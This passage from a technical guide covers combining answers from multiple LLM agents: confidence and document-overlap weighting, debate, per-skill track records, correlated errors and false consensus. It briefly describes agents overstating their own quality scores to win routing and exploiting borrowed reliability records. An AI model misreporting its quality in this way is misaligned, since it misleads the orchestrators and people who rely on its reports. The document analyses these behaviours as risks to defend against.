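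For example, one question asked for a film that met several conditions, and the right answer was *Last Christmas*. One attempt found it, while three others chose *Crazy Rich Asians*. The token-probability weights were 7.53 for the right attempt and between 7.54 and 7.96 for the three wrong ones, so the wrong answer won easily. The overlap weights were 0.115 for the right attempt and at most 0.028 for each of the wrong ones, so the right answer won despite having only one vote.

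Such cases account for most of the advantage. On 122 BrowseComp-Plus questions, only one or two of Tongyi-DeepResearch's eight attempts were right. The overlap vote chose the right answer on 84% of these questions, compared with 49% for token probabilities.

Weighting by stated confidence gave less predictable results. After each answer, the researchers asked the agent for a number from 0 to 100 and used it as the answer's weight. This method beat the majority vote in 12 pairs, tied in two and lost in six. The changes were also larger, ranging from a gain of 7.6 percentage points for Kimi-K2.5 on BrowseComp to a loss of 5.8 for Tongyi-DeepResearch on GAIA. Stated confidence did better than document overlap in four pairs, tied in three and did worse in 13.

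Combining stated confidence with overlap beat overlap alone in nine pairs. But the researchers tuned the weighting of the two signals for each pair on the same questions they used for scoring, so this result is optimistic.

Document overlap works only when the answer depends on retrieved text. When the agents had to answer with a bare name, the overlap vote did no better than token probabilities. The overlap vote can also favor a worker that finds the right page but misreads it. On BrowseComp-Plus, the vote failed on 26 of the 616 questions that Tongyi-DeepResearch got right at least once, and 24 of those failures happened this way. A planted document would also increase the weight of any worker that copied from it.

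### Passing confidence between agents in a debate

In a *debate*, agents read each other's answers and may revise their own before the final vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier mathematical model to explain why this often fails to beat a majority vote over the original answers. In that model, identical agents treat every answer they read as one more piece of evidence.

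Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to ten past votes, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from identical agents. On average, three are right, which brings its tally to nine to six, still 60%. In this model, debate can help or hurt on a particular question, but it doesn't change average accuracy.

If right answers come with twice the confidence of wrong ones, and the agent counts them double, the tally becomes 12 to 6 and the agent's chance of being right rises to 67%. If the wrong answers come with twice the confidence, that chance falls to 53%. Sharing confidence therefore helps only if right answers come with higher confidence and the agents take it into account.

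Zhu and colleagues train agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. The training rewards right answers, and it rewards scores that are high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. They also start debates from a more varied set of answers, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. On six question-answering benchmarks, their methods consistently beat ordinary debate and majority voting.

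*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) adds calibrated confidence scores to the debate without this training. Its method, ConfMAD, had the highest or second-highest accuracy on each dataset in most cases. ConfMAD did worse in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026), which tested it on pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and a single round of debate. The table shows changes in F1, a measure similar to accuracy, compared with the better of the two models working alone. The confidence-based rows use stated confidence.

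| Method | Yes-no questions | Stance detection (VAST) | Stance detection (EZStance) | Hate speech | College exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| ConfMAD | −5.3 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −2.8 | +4.4 |
| Weighted vote over all answers | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +3.8 |

Telling the agents each other's confidence made little difference here, but a vote over four answers helped. Each of the two agents contributed one answer from before the debate and one from after it. The orchestrator fits a weight for each of these four sources on a separate set of questions, then multiplies it by the log-odds of the answer's confidence. The vote kept most of the gain on exam questions and avoided the large losses on the other tasks, probably because when an agent was talked out of a right answer, its original answer still counted in the vote.

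Elahi and colleagues correct each model's confidence separately before using it in any of these methods. This correction matters less when one model produces all the attempts, because its overconfidence affects every vote. When the attempts come from different models, uncorrected confidence favors whichever model tends to report higher numbers. Two workers that report 90%, like D in the earlier example, outvote two that report 70%, like E, by 1.8 to 1.4. Once D's 90% is corrected to 60% and E's 70% to 80%, D's side loses by 1.2 to 1.6. The same problem explains why MARGIN's corrections helped so much in votes among 18 models. Tuning one softmax temperature for the whole group would not fix this, because it changes how much the differences in confidence count but not which model reports the higher number.

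Confidences from a debate also aren't independent, since each agent has read the other's reasoning. Suppose two agents agree on an answer and each has a corrected confidence of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. Elahi and colleagues instead multiply the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on separate questions. The median discount was 0.65, which lowers the odds in this example to about 6 to 1, or 86%. The discount roughly halved the calibration error of the final confidence, from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It doesn't change which answer wins, but without it, an orchestrator that accepts answers above a confidence threshold would accept too many.

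## Building a track record for each kind of subtask

The weights in the previous section were based on the output, for example on a worker's stated confidence or the overlap between its answer and its sources. A track record is based on earlier subtasks, so a worker can't improve it by sounding sure. But it gives the same weight to everything a worker produces on one kind of subtask, so it can help choose between workers but not between several runs of the same worker.

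### Claimed quality and measured quality

Agents on open networks often advertise their own quality scores, but an orchestrator that relies on these scores instead of keeping its own records can do worse than one that chooses at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) describes a simulation with ten workers whose true quality was between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put them at the top of the list. Choosing the highest claim therefore always picked one of the three, and the average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

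False claims do more harm when they are more common and more exaggerated. In ten of Prakash's 36 variations, choosing by claims did worse than choosing at random, mainly where at least 30% of the workers exaggerated by a medium or large amount. With few or mild exaggerators, choosing by claims could beat random choice, but it never did as well as choosing by true quality. A real track record is only an estimate of true quality, so 0.95 is an upper limit on what it could achieve here.

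Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks with real Claude models. Choosing the model with the highest claimed quality sent every task to a version of Claude Haiku restricted to one or two sentences, which averaged 8.90 out of 10. Choosing at random and choosing by verified quality both averaged 9.30. Choosing by verified quality always selected Claude Sonnet, which was also the judge, so this small test gives no evidence that using a measured record beats choosing at random.

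Agents' claims can mislead even when no agent is cheating, because the weakest agent can also be the most overconfident, as Gemini was in the earlier coding tests.

### Five steps

An orchestrator can build a measured record as follows.

1. Define the kinds of subtask, such as writing tests, changing a database or searching the literature.
2. After each subtask, log the worker, the kind of work, the outcome and how the orchestrator found out. "Worker" here means one combination of model version, prompt and tools.
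3. Estimate each worker's reliability on each kind, starting from a cautious assumption that the outcomes gradually override.
4. Let old outcomes fade, so that recent ones count for more.
5. When the model or the prompt changes, start a new record or carry over a small part of the old one.

Many systems log agreement or peer ratings, which are easier to get than correctness. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) records whether a worker agreed with the group's final answer. When the majority is wrong, it therefore logs a failure for any worker that was right and a success for every worker that made the mistake. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents score one another's solutions, and scores from agents with higher reputations count for more. If the most reputable agents share a misconception, the ratings will reinforce it. Agreement can indicate reliability under some assumptions,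 but a test or an answer key is much safer when one exists.

The log also has gaps if the orchestrator learns outcomes only for the workers it chose, so the orchestrator should occasionally try or check the others. Lou and colleagues do this with a selection rule that favors rarely used agents.

### Estimating reliability from a few outcomes

A worker that has succeeded four times in four attempts has a success rate of 100%. Taken literally, this gives it an infinite log-odds weight, and no number of other workers could ever outvote it. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a smoothed estimate:

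reliability = (*ρ* + successes) / (2*ρ* + outcomes)

The formula adds *ρ* successes and *ρ* failures to the worker's logged results, where *ρ* is the *prior strength*. With a prior strength of 5, four successes in four attempts give 9/14, or 64%, and a log-odds weight of 0.59 when there are two options. A worker with no history gets 50%.

The prior strength can decide which worker ranks first. Suppose a second worker has succeeded 70 times in 100. With *ρ* = 5, its estimate is 75/110, or 68%, so it ranks above the newcomer. With *ρ* = 1, a common choice in reputation systems, the newcomer's estimate is 5/6, or 83%, and the second worker's is only 70%.

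The orchestrator can also start from an estimate other than 50%. If workers usually succeed on 80% of a certain kind of subtask, it can start with eight imaginary successes in ten attempts. Four successes in four real attempts then raise the estimate to 12/14, or about 86%.

Even a record that looks substantial can be imprecise. If a worker has succeeded on 70% of 24 subtasks, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is

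√(0.7 × 0.3 / 24) = 0.094

or about 9 percentage points. The worker's true rate could easily be 55% or 85%. Now suppose one worker truly succeeds 75% of the time and another 65%, and each has 24 outcomes. The weaker worker will have the better record almost one time in five. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 84 outcomes.

Five workers and eight kinds of subtask make 40 separate records, so collecting 24 outcomes for each would take 960 verified results.

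### Letting old outcomes fade

The usual way to favor recent outcomes is to multiply the stored successes and failures by a factor slightly below one before adding each new result. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts this method from the beta reputation system of Jøsang and Ismail, which predates language-model agents. After many outcomes, a factor of 0.96 gives nearly the same estimate as MARGIN's moving average.

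Fading limits how much evidence can accumulate. With a factor of 0.9, a worker's stored outcomes can never add up to more than 10. If the prior strength is 1, the estimated success rate of a worker that never fails therefore stays below 11/12, or 92%.

Outcomes can also lose weight as they age. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), they lose half their weight every three days. A worker with 18 successes in 20 attempts starts with an estimated success rate of 86%. After nine idle days, its 20 outcomes count as 2.5 and the estimate is 72%, falling toward 50%. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) also reduces the weight of the imaginary starting outcomes, so the same worker's estimate would stay at 86% while the evidence behind it shrinks. An orchestrator that uses this second method must also check the amount of evidence, or it will trust a stale record as much as a fresh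 one.

Fading old outcomes by age makes most sense for outside services whose owners may change them without notice. A fixed model doesn't get worse by sitting idle, so for a worker that the orchestrator's own team controls, fading old outcomes as new ones arrive is enough to follow changes in the workload.

A known change of model needs a larger correction. Suppose the old version of a worker succeeded 40 times in 50 and the new version has succeeded 3 times in 10. With a prior strength of 5, the estimated success rate for the new version is 69% if we keep the whole history, 40% if we discard the old record, and 53% if we keep a fifth of the old record, counted as 8 successes in 10. How much to keep depends on how similar the two versions are, but the choice soon matters little after a few checks on the new version.

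### One score per worker or one per skill

A single score can hide large differences between skills. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) measured three small models on math, reading and coding questions. Gemma-3-4B got 81% of the math questions right but only 13% of the reading questions. Phi-4-mini got 62% in math and 84% in reading. Over all the questions, including coding, Gemma scored 40% and Phi 52%. An orchestrator with one score per worker would therefore send Phi the math questions too, even though Phi scored 19 points lower than Gemma on them.

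Differences in difficulty can distort a record in the same way. Suppose worker H has done 80 easy subtasks with 90% success and 20 hard ones with 40%, while worker J has done 20 easy ones with 95% success and 80 hard ones with 50%. J is better at both, but H's overall rate is 80% and J's is 59%. An orchestrator will produce this pattern if it sends its hardest work to its best worker. It should therefore log difficulty where it can, or compare workers on the same subtasks.

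Splitting the record into skills leaves fewer outcomes for each. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, address this by borrowing outcomes from related skills at a reduced weight *β*:

estimate = (own successes + *β* × related successes) / (own outcomes + *β* × related outcomes)

Suppose a worker has two outcomes on database changes, averaging 0.5, and 20 on related work, averaging 0.9. With *β* = 0.1, the 20 related outcomes count as two, and the estimate for database changes is (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2) = 0.7. With *β* = 1, which treats the two skills as the same, the estimate would be 0.86. The related outcomes matter less as the worker does more database changes. Once it has 20 outcomes on them, still averaging 0.5, the estimate with *β* = 0.1 falls to 0.54.

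The formula has no prior, but the orchestrator can add one. A prior strength of 5 lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.56, which is more cautious for a worker with only two direct outcomes. Agents can exploit borrowing to look reliable at a skill they lack. The orchestrator can limit this by requiring some direct evidence on that skill before any borrowing.

### When separate records pay

Xia and Wang first studied the question in a simulation with 12 workers and four skills, with related skills grouped together to form two groups. They measured how far the chosen worker's true success rate on a skill fell short of the best worker's.

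One score per worker was good enough when workers differed little. When they differed a lot, separate records were enough without borrowing if each worker had many outcomes per skill, but borrowing helped if there were few. With one outcome per worker and skill, borrowing reduced the average shortfall from 0.176 to 0.107. A borrowing weight of 0.1 achieved almost all of the possible gain.

Borrowing between unrelated skills did slight harm. Xia and Wang therefore suggest using the log to estimate how strongly workers' performance on one skill correlates with their performance on another. The orchestrator would borrow in proportion to that correlation, and not at all if it is zero or negative.

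They then analyzed published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for payments, music, notes and so on. The 14 agents combined older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with different control programs. Each had attempted the same 168 tasks, which Xia and Wang sorted into seven skills by the main app involved, giving 24 outcomes for each agent on each skill.

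The best single agent succeeded on 48.8% of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%. Different agents led on different apps, even when they used the same model. With GPT-4o, for example, one control program did best at payments and another at music.

These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Xia and Wang used the same outcomes to choose the best agents and to measure their success. If three agents each had a 50% chance of success on every app, independently of one another, choosing the one that did best on each app's 24 outcomes would still appear to gain about five points over the best single agent. This false gain would be smaller for the AppWorld agents because they attempted the same tasks and so partly shared their luck, but larger because there were 14 agents to choose from.

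The table shows results for all tasks, for three difficulty levels, and for a harder set of 380 tasks. The last column is the gain in average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from choosing by app.

| Tasks | Outcomes per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
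| Difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

On the harder set, the gain almost vanished. Xia and Wang attribute the differences to the correlation between apps. In their account, borrowing is safe when skills are related, but when skills are very closely related, the same agent tends to be best at all of them, so separate records add little. This is plausible, but the gain was also largest where each agent had the fewest outcomes, which is the pattern we would expect if much of the gain came from luck. Fewer outcomes also make success rates noisier, which lowers the measured correlation.

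An orchestrator can use its existing log to test whether choosing a worker for each skill beats using the single best worker. It can choose the best worker for each skill on half of the log, then compare those choices with the best single worker on the other half. Xia and Wang treat three points as the minimum gain that justifies choosing by skill, though they measure the gain on the same outcomes they use to choose the workers.

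### Similar questions instead of fixed categories

Some systems look up how each worker did on similar questions instead of using a list of skills. Liu and colleagues convert every question into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), find a worker's most similar past questions and average its outcomes on them, with slightly more weight on the closest matches. They then put this average into the smoothed formula. The formula counts all the retrieved questions, even those that aren't similar, so a completely new kind of subtask can get a confident estimate from irrelevant history.

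One study tested nine models from seven companies on five benchmarks. A majority vote averaged 87.0% accuracy, and a vote weighted by each model's history averaged 87.3%, a difference of about eight questions out of 4,466.

The record was more useful for saving calls. EMS calls the most reliable workers first and stops once the remaining votes can't change the winner. It needed 5.84 workers per question instead of nine, with the same average accuracy as the full vote. Most of the saving came from stopping early, since early stopping with a random order needed only 6.32. One fixed ranking of the workers needed 5.71, slightly fewer than a separate ranking for each question, but the separate rankings used fewer tokens.

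Σ-Mem also represents questions as vectors, but it doesn't keep the individual outcomes. It stores one matrix per worker, which begins at zero. After each question, the central model supplies a vector *φ* of length 1, and the system updates the worker's matrix *M*:

new *M* = *γ* × old *M* + *η* × outcome × *φφ*ᵀ

The outcome is +1 if the worker was right and −1 if it was wrong. The constant *γ* is slightly below one and makes old outcomes fade, and *η* sets the size of each update. To read the worker's reliability on a new question with vector *φ*, the system calculates *φ*ᵀ*Mφ*. Multiplied out, this is

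score = *η* × sum over past questions of (fading × outcome × similarity²)

A recent success on a question with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.81 (times *η*), while a failure on one with a similarity of 0.3 subtracts only 0.09. The matrix stays the same size no matter how many outcomes are added to it.

These scores are sensible weights when workers choose between two options. If three workers have the same number of similar past questions and accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their scores will be roughly in proportion to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the strong worker correctly outvotes the other two.

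### What Σ-Mem gained

Feng and colleagues tested the system on 17,403 questions from six benchmarks outside its training material, with the same three small workers. After each question, the system learned which workers had been right. Weighting votes by track record gave the right answer 60.9 to 61.0% of the time, depending on which of five central models supplied the vectors. A majority vote was right 59.1% of the time, and the best single worker, Gemma, 57.5%.

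Nearly all of the gain over majority voting came from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The table shows results with the smallest central model, separating BBH from the other five benchmarks.

| Method | BBH | Other five | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.8% | 80.8% | 59.1% |
| Vote weighted by record | 27.5% | 80.9% | 60.9% |
| Worker with the best record | 28.5% | 79.9% | 60.7% |
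| Gemma alone | 28.7% | 74.8% | 57.5% |

On the other five benchmarks, the weighted vote got only four more of the 10,892 questions right than the majority vote did. On BBH, Gemma was more than twice as accurate as either of the other workers, so a majority vote let two weak workers overrule a better one. Following Gemma on BBH and using a majority vote on the other benchmarks would have been right 61.3% of the time, more than any of the weighted votes. This rule was chosen in hindsight, but a few dozen outcomes would be enough to reveal a lead that large.

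The weighted vote can also go wrong on hard questions, because a worker that is wrong more than half the time on similar questions gets a negative score. If all the workers have negative scores, an answer that two of them agree on gets a lower total than it would from either alone. When there are many possible answers, agreement should raise the total instead, because workers that are usually wrong can still deserve positive weights. This may be why the weighted vote did slightly worse on BBH than following the worker with the best record.

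Feng and colleagues varied the share of questions with known outcomes from 5% to 100%, and accuracy rose with that share. Old evidence lost weight even after questions with no known outcome, so when feedback was rare, the record was both smaller and more out of date.

### When the history misleads

Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when past reliability no longer predicts performance. They took 2,685 math, reading and coding questions and identified the strongest worker on each source. Then, on some of the questions that this worker got right and another got wrong, they swapped the two workers' answers. To the system, the reliable worker seemed to have become unreliable and the other to have improved.

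With no swaps, choosing the worker with the best record on similar questions was right 64.6 to 77.4% of the time. Choosing by a single score per worker across all subjects was right only 51.4% of the time, less than the 55.7% from always choosing Gemma. This was partly due to the settings, which made the single score fade by 10% after every question. The score therefore depended on at most a few dozen recent outcomes and often followed random streaks.

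With swaps on 90% of the eligible questions, one worker was clearly best overall, and the single score did about as well as the more detailed record (75.2% versus 74.8 to 76.9%).

When half of the eligible questions had swaps, choosing by the record was right only 56.2 to 57.9% of the time. When the central model combined the record with its own reading of the answers, four of the five models scored 1.9 to 3.9 points lower than they had without any record.

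Feng and colleagues attribute this to a history that supports both workers equally and so gives no clear guidance. But the history wasn't entirely ambiguous. Qwen2.5-Coder was right on 62.9% of these questions, far more than the other two workers, so always choosing it would have beaten the detailed record by at least five points. An orchestrator can guard against such failures by also tracking the accuracy of its own choices, and falling back to the best single worker or a majority vote when either does better.

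### Including the orchestrator in the record

The orchestrator can often do the subtask itself, so it also needs a record of its own success. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a follow-up to Σ-Mem, estimates the reliability of the central model and its advisers together. It uses a form of regression to predict whether a proposed answer is right, given the question and the answer. Each prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty, and new outcomes change uncertain estimates the most.

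Suppose the orchestrator is right 65% of the time alone and 85% of the time with reliable advice, but unreliable advice lowers its accuracy to 50%. If the best adviser has probability *T* of being reliable, consulting it gives an expected accuracy of 0.85*T* + 0.50(1 − *T*). This exceeds 65% only when *T* is above 43%. For a stronger orchestrator that is right 80% of the time alone and 65% with bad advice, *T* would have to be above 75%.

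In one test on six harder benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone and 69.8% after reading the answers of six advisers. When the researchers replaced the advisers' answers with plausible wrong ones, its accuracy fell to 50.6%. Given the reliability record, it scored 76.1% with the original answers and 68.6% with the wrong ones. The share of questions on which it took advice dropped from 90% to 21%.

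The estimates became useful after feedback on about 170 questions, less than 1% of the total. Each question can provide an outcome for every adviser, so there were probably several times as many individual outcomes.

A lead agent can use the same method to choose workers before they start. In a test with 6,404 subtasks, a lead agent broke complex questions into parts and gave each part to a worker. It completed more tasks when it chose workers by their predicted reliability on the particular subtask than when it chose them by their overall number of past successes. When the lead agent could check each report exactly and keep trying other workers, both ways of choosing eventually reached the same completion rate, but choosing by predicted reliability took fewer calls.

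## When agreement between workers is evidence

Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and all three agree. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so their shared answer is right with probability 51.2/(51.2 + 0.8) = 98.5%. If the workers are effectively copies of one another, the second and third answers add no evidence, so the probability stays at 80%.

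Real workers fall somewhere between copying and independence. If the three act as copies on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, they are all right 65.6% of the time and all wrong 10.4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 86% of the time. Even if they act as copies on only one question in ten, the error rate of their unanimous answers rises from 1.5% to 4.8%. The orchestrator can't tell from three matching answers how often the workers fail together.

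### The effective number of workers

A common formula converts *N* workers with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two workers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if the workers always fail on the same items. With *r* = 0.5, ten workers count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent workers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

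*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* derives the formula from the variance in the share of workers that are right on an item. For *N* independent workers of accuracy *p*, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. A correlation of *r* between workers multiplies it by 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, and the effective number is the size of an independent team with the same variance. The derivation assumes that all workers are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. The formula describes how much the share varies, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote or the chance that a unanimous answer is right.

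Workers can have highly correlated errors without influencing each other. Ten runs of one model are separate random draws, but they tend to fail on the same questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured an average correlation of 0.78 between runs of the same model, across 13 small open models and five sets of math, science and knowledge questions. At that level, thirty runs provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent runs. As runs are added, a vote among them settles on the model's most common answer, and if that answer is wrong, more runs make the vote more likely to return it.

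A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations that judged product labels counted as only 2.6 votes but did better than any single member. The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models counted as about two votes when each answer was either right or wrong, and as 2.3 to 3.8 when the goal was to reproduce how human opinions were divided.

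### How often models make the same mistake

When two workers both get a question wrong, they can also give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study used 71 models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

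Suppose two workers each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, an answer they share is right 98% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, this falls to 96%. If they also both get 10% of questions wrong, instead of the 4% that independence implies, it falls to 92%.

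When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer. The increase was about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and two on HELM, after adjustment for accuracy and other features. Sharing a base architecture added almost eight points on the Hugging Face questions. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. These are statistical associations, so they don't establish the cause. Shared training data and components are the obvious explanation for models from one developer. Strong models make few careless errors, so more of their failures probably involve a tempting wrong option, an ambiguous question or a faulty answer key, which can affect other strong models too. An orchestrator that builds a panel from the three most accurate models may therefore choose models that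 tend to make the same errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models were right 68% of the time on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes.

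All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. Two independent judges with the same average accuracy and evenly spread mistakes would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, so agreement among the nine models was roughly as strong as evidence as agreement between two such judges. Some of the unanimous wrong answers were on close calls where people also disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

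### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

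The weak models in the vote, including two that scored below 60%, don't fully explain the result. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that average would be right at least 98% of the time. Models of similar ability also answered more alike than models from the same developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

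At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group has the answer but voting can't extract it. That somewhat overstates the group's knowledge, since with 15 models and four options, some right answers will be lucky guesses.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions. Several of the hardest ones referred to a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. An orchestrator can cause the same problem by leaving a necessary file out of its instructions. Every worker may then make the same plausible guess, whichever model it runs on.

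Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than one reviewer's approval. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that this can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. In an extreme example, five reviewers each independently approve 80% of good releases. One bad release in five has a well-hidden defect that fools all five reviewers, and they all reject the other bad ones. One reviewer's approval is then four times as likely for a good release as for a bad one, but five approvals are only 1.6 times as likely (0.8⁵ = 33%, against 20%). A four-to-one split can come only from a good release.

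### Shared bias in Fermi estimates

Combining workers' answers should work better for numerical estimates than for multiple-choice questions, because one worker's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

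Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that question, which all its attempts share, and a remainder that varies between attempts. For the typical model, the shared part accounted for 91% of the variance. Averaging reduces only the remainder, so a team of thirty copies had an error 1.7% lower than a single agent's. If each model's attempts had been scattered evenly around the right answer, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

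Combining different models didn't remove the bias either. Each of the 15 models overestimated on average. If their biases had been independent, combining the models would have cut the average bias by a factor of 3.87 (the square root of 15), but the bias didn't shrink at all. Errors on individual questions did partly cancel. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one member, but wasn't clearly better than copies of its best member. None of 4,928 mixed teams significantly beat copies of the most accurate model.

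The companion study by the same researchers was more favorable to mixing models. A team of five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 1.45, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. Neither study tested the largest commercial models.

Some of the apparent shared error comes from mistakes in the answer key, which gives one person 2 × 10⁹⁰ ancestors. In the companion study, the correlation between models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41 after excluding questions on which the typical estimate was more than a thousand times too high or too low. This probably overcorrects, because on some of those questions the key was right and all the models were badly wrong.

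### How discussion creates false consensus

Suppose five workers take turns reporting whether the batch endpoint from the earlier release check verifies permission for every account. The first skims the code and says yes. The other four read that report, find it plausible and agree. The orchestrator now has five matching reports based on one careless reading.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured this effect by comparing panels that communicated with panels of the same agents answering the same questions without communicating. Each agent was one of four open models with one of five styles of prompt. Some panels communicated by debate and others in a chain, where each agent saw all earlier answers before giving its own. The table shows what share of the agents that were right without communication became wrong with it, and what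 share of those that were wrong became right.

| Questions | Communication | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in agents' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Chain | 31.7% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Debate | 25.6% | 11.1% | +3.2 |
| GSM8K | Chain | 6.1% | 54.5% | +5.7 |
| GSM8K | Debate | 5.9% | 54.7% | +5.9 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the chain, nearly a third of the agents that had been right switched to a wrong answer. Average accuracy hardly changed, because only about a fifth of agents had been right to begin with and about as many switched from wrong to right. An orchestrator that measured only accuracy would not detect that the votes had become much less independent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, communication mostly corrected errors.

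Agents failed together more often when they saw more of one another's answers. Without communication, the correlation between the failures of two agents with different models and prompts was about 0.35. Arranging agents in a chain raised it by 0.18, and having them debate raised it by 0.12. When only one central agent saw the others' answers, the correlation rose by just 0.01.

Communication between workers doesn't always make their agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. Huang and colleagues also used the share of votes for the winning answer as a measure of confidence. Its average calibration error was 0.18 without communication, 0.19 after a chain and 0.15 after a debate. Without communication, the vote share often understated how likely the answer was to be correct, so some convergence helped. The chain's calibration error varied most between question sets and was highest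 on TruthfulQA.

Huang and colleagues then trained a program that used both the communicating and the silent panel to predict whether a panel's answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for vote share. Most of that gain came from modeling the dependence within the communicating panel. Adding the silent panel raised AUROC only from 0.813 to 0.819, so running every panel twice may not be worthwhile.

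When five copies of a model debated Fermi estimates for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error was essentially unchanged. Agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved by at least as much, and their answers spread further apart. This suggests that reading other agents' answers caused the convergence but not the small gain in accuracy, which came from revising. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, likewise found that teams of ten copies did better when each agent corrected its own answers alone than when they debated.

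*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) warns that agents can agree on the answer to a medical question without agreeing on the reasoning behind it.

### Making agreement more informative

The easiest precaution is to record every worker's answer before any worker sees another's. The orchestrator can still hold a discussion afterwards, but it should measure agreement on the first answers. If a three-to-two split becomes unanimous after discussion, the orchestrator should look for a new fact or calculation that explains the change, because without one the extra agreement is weak evidence.

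Varying the workers helps only if it changes which items they fail on, and different prompts do little to change that. Huang and colleagues found that sharing a prompt style added less than 0.01 to the correlation between two agents, while sharing a model added 0.10. The estimate for models is uncertain, because leaving model sharing out of the analysis barely changed the fit. Kohli tried a reworded prompt, a reversed order of options and a higher sampling temperature, and the nine judges still counted as about 2.2 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.9.

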